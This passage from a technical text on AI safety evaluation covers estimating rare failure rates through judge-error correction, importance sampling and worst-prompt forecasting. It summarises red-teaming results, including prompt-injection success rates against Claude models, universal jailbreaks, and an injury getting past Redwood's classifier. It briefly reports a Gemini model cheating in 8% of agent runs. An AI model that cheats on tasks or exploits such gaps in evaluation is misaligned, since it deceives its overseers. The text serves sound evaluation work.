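The judge's sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of unsafe outputs that it flags, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of safe outputs that it passes. If the true failure rate is $\theta$, the judge flags a share

$$f=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

A judge that catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs reports $0.95\times0.001+0.01\times0.999\approx1.1\%$ when the truth is 0.1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves the equation for $\theta$, which gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

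$$\hat\theta=\frac{f+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

The evaluator has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from outputs that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to divide the labelling effort that shortens the interval.

When failures are rare, a small error in the specificity causes a large relative error in the estimated failure rate. In the example, an evaluator who puts the false-positive rate at 0.9% instead of 1% gets an estimate of 0.21%, about twice the true failure rate, and one who puts it at 1.1% gets a negative estimate. Measuring the false-positive rate with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would take about a million labelled safe outputs. In one dataset in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity was based on only three labels, and three of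 the four corrected rates fell below zero.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets corrected failure rates that come out negative to zero. Its classifier wrongly flagged 3 of 94 negative cases, which is compatible with a false-positive rate from 0.7% to 9%. Failures may still occur when the corrected rate from such data is zero, so a safety report should also give the rate's upper limit.

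When failures are rare, having people check every output the judge flags takes less work. Among 100,000 outputs with a true failure rate of 0.1%, the judge flags about 1,094, of which 95 are real failures. Dividing 95 by the sensitivity of 0.95 gives the correct total of 100. This method requires enough known failures to estimate the sensitivity, but not the specificity.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because its denominator is close to zero. The paper also considers an alternative, PPI++, which starts from the failure rate in a human-labelled set and adjusts it using the difference between the judge's flag rates on the full test and on the labelled set. Reusing one model's calibration for another assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both. That may be false if one model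 was trained against the judge, which may explain why the cost model and GPT-4 disagreed about Safe RLHF's answers.

Judge errors matter even more for individual prompts. With 1,000 responses per prompt, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about ten false flags on each, so almost every prompt appears to fail at least once under both the uniform and the concentrated policy. Angell and colleagues count requests with any harmful response in 10,000, so a false-positive rate of only 0.01% on every request would make 63% of requests appear to fail. Olmo appeared to fail on 17.9% of requests, so the judge's false-positive rate was lower than that on Olmo's responses, but it may differ for other models.

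Confidence intervals also have to account for the fact that responses to the same prompt tend to be similar. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does this by resampling whole papers instead of individual comparisons, and an evaluator of a language model can resample whole prompts. The concentrated policy might fail 1,000 times in a million responses, with every failure on the same one of 1,000 prompts. Treating the responses as independent would then give a standard error of 0.003 percentage points, when the correct figure is about 0.1 percentage points.

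### Failures too rare to sample

It takes about three million safe responses in a row to show at 95% confidence that a prompt's failure rate is below one in a million. Importance sampling can reduce this number. The evaluator draws responses from an altered model $q$ that fails more often, then weights each failure by how much less likely it is under the original policy $\pi$:

$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,\mathbf 1[y_i\text{ is unsafe}].$$

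Suppose the only unsafe response has a probability of 0.0001 under the original model and 0.1 under the altered one. About 50 of 500 responses from the altered model will then be unsafe. Each has weight $0.0001/0.1=0.001$, so the estimate is $50\times0.001/500=0.0001$, which matches the probability under the original model.

Angell and colleagues create the altered model by adding a vector to the original model's internal activations. The vector is the difference between the average activations on unsafe and safe examples. To keep the altered model similar to the original, they also mix the two models' next-token probabilities and switch back to the original model partway through the response. Their method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary responses. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate failure rates around 0.0001.

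That comparison is weak for the rarest failures, because at a failure rate of 0.0001, 10,000 ordinary responses contain only one failure on average. The researchers also left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no failure. Their estimate of $5\times10^{-12}$ for one request to Phi-4 therefore has no independent check.

Importance sampling can also give a falsely low estimate if the altered model rarely produces some kinds of failure. If the example had a second unsafe response, with probability 0.001 under the original model but only one in a million under the altered one, the true failure rate would be 0.0011. A run of 500 samples would miss the second response 99.95% of the time, leaving the estimate near 0.0001. If that response did appear once, its weight of 1,000 would raise the estimate to about 2, which is impossible for a probability. The estimator is correct on average,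 but nearly every run would give an estimate about 11 times too low.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train a copy of the model to produce a rare event more often, while limiting how far the copy departs from the original. The training uses a substitute score, so it needs no examples of the event. They test the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they can establish independently. On GPT-2, for events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates from 128 responses were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. However, some of these events were only the presence of particular tokens, which is much easier to define than harm.

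*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a second model. It pauses generation at intervals, groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to lead to failure, and continues more copies of those that seem more likely to fail. Suppose there are 100 unfinished responses, each with weight 0.01, and 98 look harmless while two look dangerous. The method continues 50 copies from each group, giving each copy a weight of 0.0196 in the harmless-looking group and 0.0004 in the dangerous-looking group. If five of the dangerous-looking copies end in failure and no others do, the estimated failure rate is $5\times0.0004=0.2\%$. The estimate is unbiased however the evaluator groups the responses, but poor grouping makes it less precise. The evaluator can also reuse the same responses if the definition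 of failure changes.

### Rare inputs

All these methods estimate the failure rate for a fixed prompt. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) instead estimates the probability that, for a random input, a model's most probable next token is a particular target token. Because decoding is greedy, this probability is the share of inputs that fail.

They used small transformers with one, two or four layers and eight artificial input distributions. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. They tested four estimation methods on targets with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, with a budget of about 65,000 model calls. Two methods used importance sampling over inputs. The other two fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and extrapolated into its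 tail, which can work even when no one can find an input that fails.

In the four-layer model, the better importance-sampling method was typically wrong by a factor of about 5, and the better extrapolation method by a factor of about 9. Guessing the same value for every target was typically wrong by a factor of about 14. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because their loss function is infinite when an estimate is zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that an evaluator would not know the true probabilities in practice.

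Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. Their own estimator splits a rare event into a series of more common steps, so that a probability of one in a billion becomes nine steps of one in ten. It had less bias than the better of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods, and often scored better when the loss penalised over- and underestimates about equally. The extrapolation method scored better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate, which is usually the less harmful error in a safety claim.

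### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict the highest failure rate among many prompts from a smaller sample. Let $Q(n)$ be the failure rate that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. For large $n$ they assume that

$$\log\frac1n=a\psi+b,\qquad \psi=-\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big),$$

and fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten prompts with the highest failure rates. Under this rule, $-\log Q(n)$ shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. If one prompt in 100 has a rate of at least $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least $10^{-4}$, the factor is 2/3. The forecast is then 0.2% for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for one in 100,000.

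The main test used prompts that asked for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. For each prompt, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful text, which takes much less computation than sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten had an average error of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude.

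In a smaller test with sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The task was easier in one respect, because 100 responses per prompt can't measure a nonzero rate below 1%, so the measured nonzero rates could span only two orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing fewer samples by stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to be among the ten worst.

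Their forecasts assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Angell and colleagues used another language model to reword requests, without trying to defeat the safety training, and found that wording can greatly change how often a model responds harmfully. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would respond harmfully to a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes about once in eight million tries. Of 25 rewrites, the one most likely to get a harmful response asked for the "leading method" to encourage such views, and its estimated rate was 28%.

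## Searching for the worst input and explaining the gap

Random sampling rarely draws the inputs on which a policy fails most often, so testers also search for them. Let $p(x)$ be the failure rate at input $x$, and let $p^\star$ be the highest failure rate at any input in a set $A$. If a search finds an input $\hat x$ in $A$, and a certified bound $B$ holds throughout $A$, then

$$p(\hat x)\le p^\star\le B.$$

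The failure rate of the worst input found, $p(\hat x)$, is a lower limit on the worst-case failure rate, and the certified bound is an upper limit. The two limits are comparable only if they refer to the same policy, decoding rule, set of inputs and definition of failure. Because the tester picked $\hat x$ for its failures, they have to estimate $p(\hat x)$ from new outputs.

### How a search finds failures

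Optimisation starts from one input, changes it slightly, and keeps the change if the output comes closer to being unsafe. In the earlier example of a continuous policy that hits an obstacle from a one-centimetre band of starts in a four-metre range, a hundred random drives would probably miss the band. A tester who can see which side of the obstacle each drive passes needs far fewer. After finding one start that passes on the left and one on the right, the tester tries the midpoint and keeps the half whose ends still pass on different sides. One of the next nine drives must hit the obstacle, because nine halvings would shrink four metres to less than one centimetre, too short to contain the band.

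A search can also use a second model to choose inputs. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a network to predict how likely a controller was to fail from a given start. The finished controller failed too rarely for the network to learn from its failures, so they used data from earlier, weaker versions. They then sampled many ordinary starts and tested the controller only on the one with the highest predicted risk.

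For a simulated car, random testing needed about 1,000 episodes to find a crash and the search needed 5. For a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, random testing needed 110,000 episodes to find a failure and the search needed 33. These are medians over five controllers. An average of 33 episodes per failure means that the chosen starts failed about 3% of the time, so at least one of them has a failure rate at least that high. The humanoid's mean failure rate under random testing was about 0.0009%.

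Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor for importance sampling, which cut the number of episodes needed to estimate the humanoid's mean failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, from 510,000 to 15,000.

A simpler search replayed the starts that had caused failures during training. It found no failures in one humanoid controller because the controller had learned to handle those starts, though it still sometimes failed in random testing. The predictor can also miss failures, if they look nothing like those of the weaker versions.

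### The high-stakes reliability study

Human testers can find failures that are hard to define formally. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to build a text generator that would never describe an injury. They gave a language model three sentences of a story and asked for a fourth in which nobody was injured. A classifier scored each sentence, and the system kept sampling until the classifier accepted one. The researchers could not use certificates because "injury" had no formal definition, so people labelled the outputs.

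They set the classifier's threshold so strictly that it rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, yet readers liked the filtered text about as much as the unfiltered text. They then used adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that cause failures and training on them. Contractors wrote sentences that the classifier wrongly accepted, another language model paraphrased these, and contractors produced more examples with a tool that suggested wording changes.

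On ordinary inputs, even the classifier without adversarial training rarely missed an injury. Of 100,033 new story excerpts with generated continuations, 2,447 contained injuries, and it missed two of them. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that filtering reduced the failure rate from 2.4% to about 0.003%. With two failures among roughly 73,000 accepted sentences, the 95% upper limit on this rate is about 0.009%.

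Targeted search found failures much faster than random sampling would. At a failure rate of 0.003%, someone reading random accepted sentences would see one failure in about 33,000, which would take 185 hours at 20 seconds per sentence. Ziegler and colleagues report that contractors needed 20 minutes per failure without the tool and 13 minutes with it. After adversarial training, they needed 44 minutes without the tool and 26 minutes with it.

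These times do not give a per-input failure rate, because the contractors could write the fourth sentence themselves and could choose one that the generator would almost never produce. Each success shows that the filter accepts some unsafe sentence, but the failure rate at that prompt also depends on how often the generator proposes such a sentence. To turn a success into a lower limit on $p^\star$, a tester would have to run the whole system many times on the same prompt.

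Adversarial training had no measurable effect on ordinary inputs, where each classifier missed two or three injuries. These counts were too small to reveal even a halving of the failure rate, which would have taken about 20 times as many excerpts to detect reliably.

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* says that the first announcement of the results was too positive. One of the researchers got a flagrant injury past the classifier after about 40 minutes. They suspect that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. The classifier was also too small to learn the adversarial examples well. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it rated more than 99% of held-out examples made with the tool as harmless, although most described injuries. The doubling of search time therefore shows resistance to one kind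 of search, and a different search might not have taken any longer.

### Ordinary and adversarial inputs in current evaluations

Developers now often report the two kinds of test separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has one section on challenging prompts and others on jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's safety training. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public tests and an adversarial one into a single index. If the five counted equally, a model that scored 99% on each public test and 50% on the adversarial one would get 89% overall, so an assessor should also ask for the separate scores.

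The number of attempts matters as much as the type of input. The table shows results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. The figures for Anthropic's Claude models come from VentureBeat and two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

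| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | graphical interface, safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
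| Opus 4.8 | general Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | general Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |

If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had independently succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, which suggests that some targets are much harder to attack than others. A beta distribution with $a=1$ and $b=20.3$ matches the results for one and ten attempts but predicts 83% for 100, so extrapolating from those results would have overstated the risk in this case.

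Opus 5 also withstood the attacks in all 129 browser scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of possible scenarios, the 95% upper limit on the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds would be 2.3%, and that limit would not apply to an attacker who devises new scenarios.

A policy's failure rate on ordinary tasks doesn't predict its failure rate under attack. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary agent tasks, and that a single attack on its chemical-weapons safeguards had a 5.7% chance of success, though the two tests measure different behaviours. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, prompt injections succeeded within 15 attempts against 2.3% of targets for the most resistant model and 94.3% for the least resistant.

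Failures can also be concentrated on a few prompts. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying language model systems, uses 50 random adversarial versions of each prompt to calculate lower and upper limits on the probability of safe behaviour. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, these limits averaged 52% and 76% over ten prompts, but on three prompts the upper limit was only 21%. For Llama-3.2-3B, another small model, the limits on one prompt were 4% and 95%, a range so wide that it is almost useless to an assessor.

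Some evaluators measure the effort needed to find a failure. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its experts found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, in every system they tested. For biological misuse, the time they needed rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this kind of testing, describes a model that took about five hours to break on a narrow class of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers working under identical conditions broke two of four models for under $300 each and failed to break the other two. Failing to break a model in one search with a limited budget does not set an upper limit on its worst-case failure rate.

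### Why the bound and the worst input found differ

A gap between the certified bound and the worst rate found can have several causes, and they call for different checks.

| Possible cause | What the evaluator sees | Check |
|---|---|---|
| loose bound | stronger searches find about the same rate | a tighter analysis or a larger network |
| weak search | more effort keeps finding worse inputs | a stronger search, planted failures |
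| false assumption | sometimes nothing, sometimes a rate above the bound | a direct test of each assumption |
| cost function disagrees with the judge | outputs that one rates safe and the other unsafe | a second judge, people reading outputs |

A bound is loose when its constants allow for worse cases than this policy encounters, or when the proof method is imprecise, as interval arithmetic was for the small ReLU network. If the bound includes a term for approximation error, the developer can also train a larger network. Suppose this lowers the bound from 5% to 3%. If the worst rate found stays at 2%, the approximation term was probably mostly slack. If that rate also falls, the smaller network may have lacked capacity. The larger network is a different policy, though, so the developer should compare several training runs of each size.

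To judge whether a search is weak, the evaluator needs to know how often it would find a real failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, writes $q_1$ for the probability that a test elicits harm from a model with elevated risk, and $q_0$ for the same probability in a model with acceptable risk. A clean result multiplies the odds that the risk is elevated by

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

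Suppose elevated risk and acceptable risk start out equally likely. If $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.1$, one clean search lowers the probability of elevated risk from 50% to 10%. If $q_0=0.85$ instead, the probability falls only to 40%, because the search nearly always succeeds against acceptable models too. If the elevated harm rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, a clean run of 520 random prompts lowers the probability to 43%.

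The developer can estimate $q_1$ by planting failures. It trains copies of the policy to fail at a known rate on one kind of input, and testers search the copies without knowing which kind. If they find 18 of 20 planted failures, the 95% lower limit on their detection rate is 72%. This figure applies only to failures about as hard to find as the planted ones. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves limits on what testers can learn from inputs and outputs alone when a model's failures depend on a hidden condition. The paper adds that typical trained models need not behave like its worst-case examples.

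An assumption can be false even when the observed failure rate is well below the bound, so the evaluator should test assumptions in that case too. If a proof assumes that the cost changes by at most 2 per unit of action, one measured change of 3 per unit shows that the assumption is false. A common error is to prove a bound for plain sampling and then deploy the model with nucleus sampling, which can raise the failure rate.

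Scoring the same outputs with both the cost function and the judge shows where they disagree, and people should then read those outputs. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an output as harmful only if at least four of five judges agreed. By this standard, Opus 4.8 resisted 89% of attacks from the family that worked best against it. Such a strict rule removes most false alarms but can miss harmful outputs. If each judge independently catches 95% of harmful outputs, the rule catches 98%, but if each catches 70%, the rule catches only 53%.

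### A worked case

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a certified upper bound of 5% on the failure rate at every prompt in a set $A$, which includes all prompts from the deployment distribution $D$. The developer draws one response to each of 100,000 prompts from $D$, and 100 are unsafe, a mean failure rate of 0.1%. A search then finds a prompt in $A$ on which 200 of 10,000 new responses are unsafe, a rate of 2%, with a 95% lower confidence limit of 1.8%.

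| Number | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| certified bound of 5% | if the assumptions hold, no prompt in $A$ fails more than 5% of the time | some prompt fails 5% of the time |
| sampled mean of 0.1% | about one response in 1,000 is unsafe on prompts from $D$ | every prompt fails about 0.1% of the time |
| worst found input at 2% | at least one prompt in $A$ fails 1.8% of the time or more | no prompt fails more than 2% of the time |

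The worst-case failure rate is therefore between 1.8% and 5%. Since the mean failure rate is 0.1%, at most 5% of prompts from $D$ can have a failure rate of 2% or more, because a larger share would push the mean above 0.1%. With the same mean and no prompt failing more than 5% of the time, the failures must be spread over at least 2% of prompts.

To explain the gap between 2% and 5%, the developer has a second judge score the 10,000 responses. It flags 210, nearly all of which the first judge also flagged, so the judges' disagreement is too small to explain the gap. The testers find 19 of 20 planted failures with rates of 4%, which makes it less likely that they missed a natural failure that large. A search with ten times the budget finds a prompt with a rate of 2.2%. A more precise analysis lowers the certified bound to 2.8%. Most of the gap therefore came from a loose bound, and the worst-case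 rate now lies between about 2.0% and 2.8% if the proof's assumptions hold.

### When the observed rate is above the bound

Suppose instead that the search had found a prompt on which 6% of responses were unsafe, above the original bound of 5%. If this was 6 responses out of 100, chance could explain it, because a prompt with a true rate of 5% gives six or more unsafe responses 38% of the time. If it was 600 out of 10,000 new responses, the probability of getting that many or more at a true rate of 5% is less than one in 100,000.

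The proof shows that the rate is at most 5% if its assumptions hold. Once the evaluator has ruled out sampling error, the higher measured rate means that either at least one assumption is false for this policy or there is an error in the proof or the software that checked it. The missing factor in the gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues was an error of this kind.

The cheapest checks should come first:

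1. Confirm that the prompt belongs to $A$.
2. Confirm that the tested system has the same weights, decoding rule and numerical precision as the policy in the proof.
3. Score the responses with the cost function that the proof uses. If the rate falls below 5%, the proof may be correct, but its definition of "unsafe" is narrower than the judge's.
4. Test the remaining assumptions near the failing prompt.
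5. Recheck the proof and its software.

If the bound holds only with a stated probability over training sets, the developer may have drawn an unlucky training set, but the bound still fails for this policy.

A single confirmed violation undermines the bound for all of $A$, because the bound may depend on the same false assumption at other prompts. To restore the guarantee, the developer would have to find that assumption and prove the bound again for a set of inputs on which it holds, rather than just remove the failing prompt from $A$.
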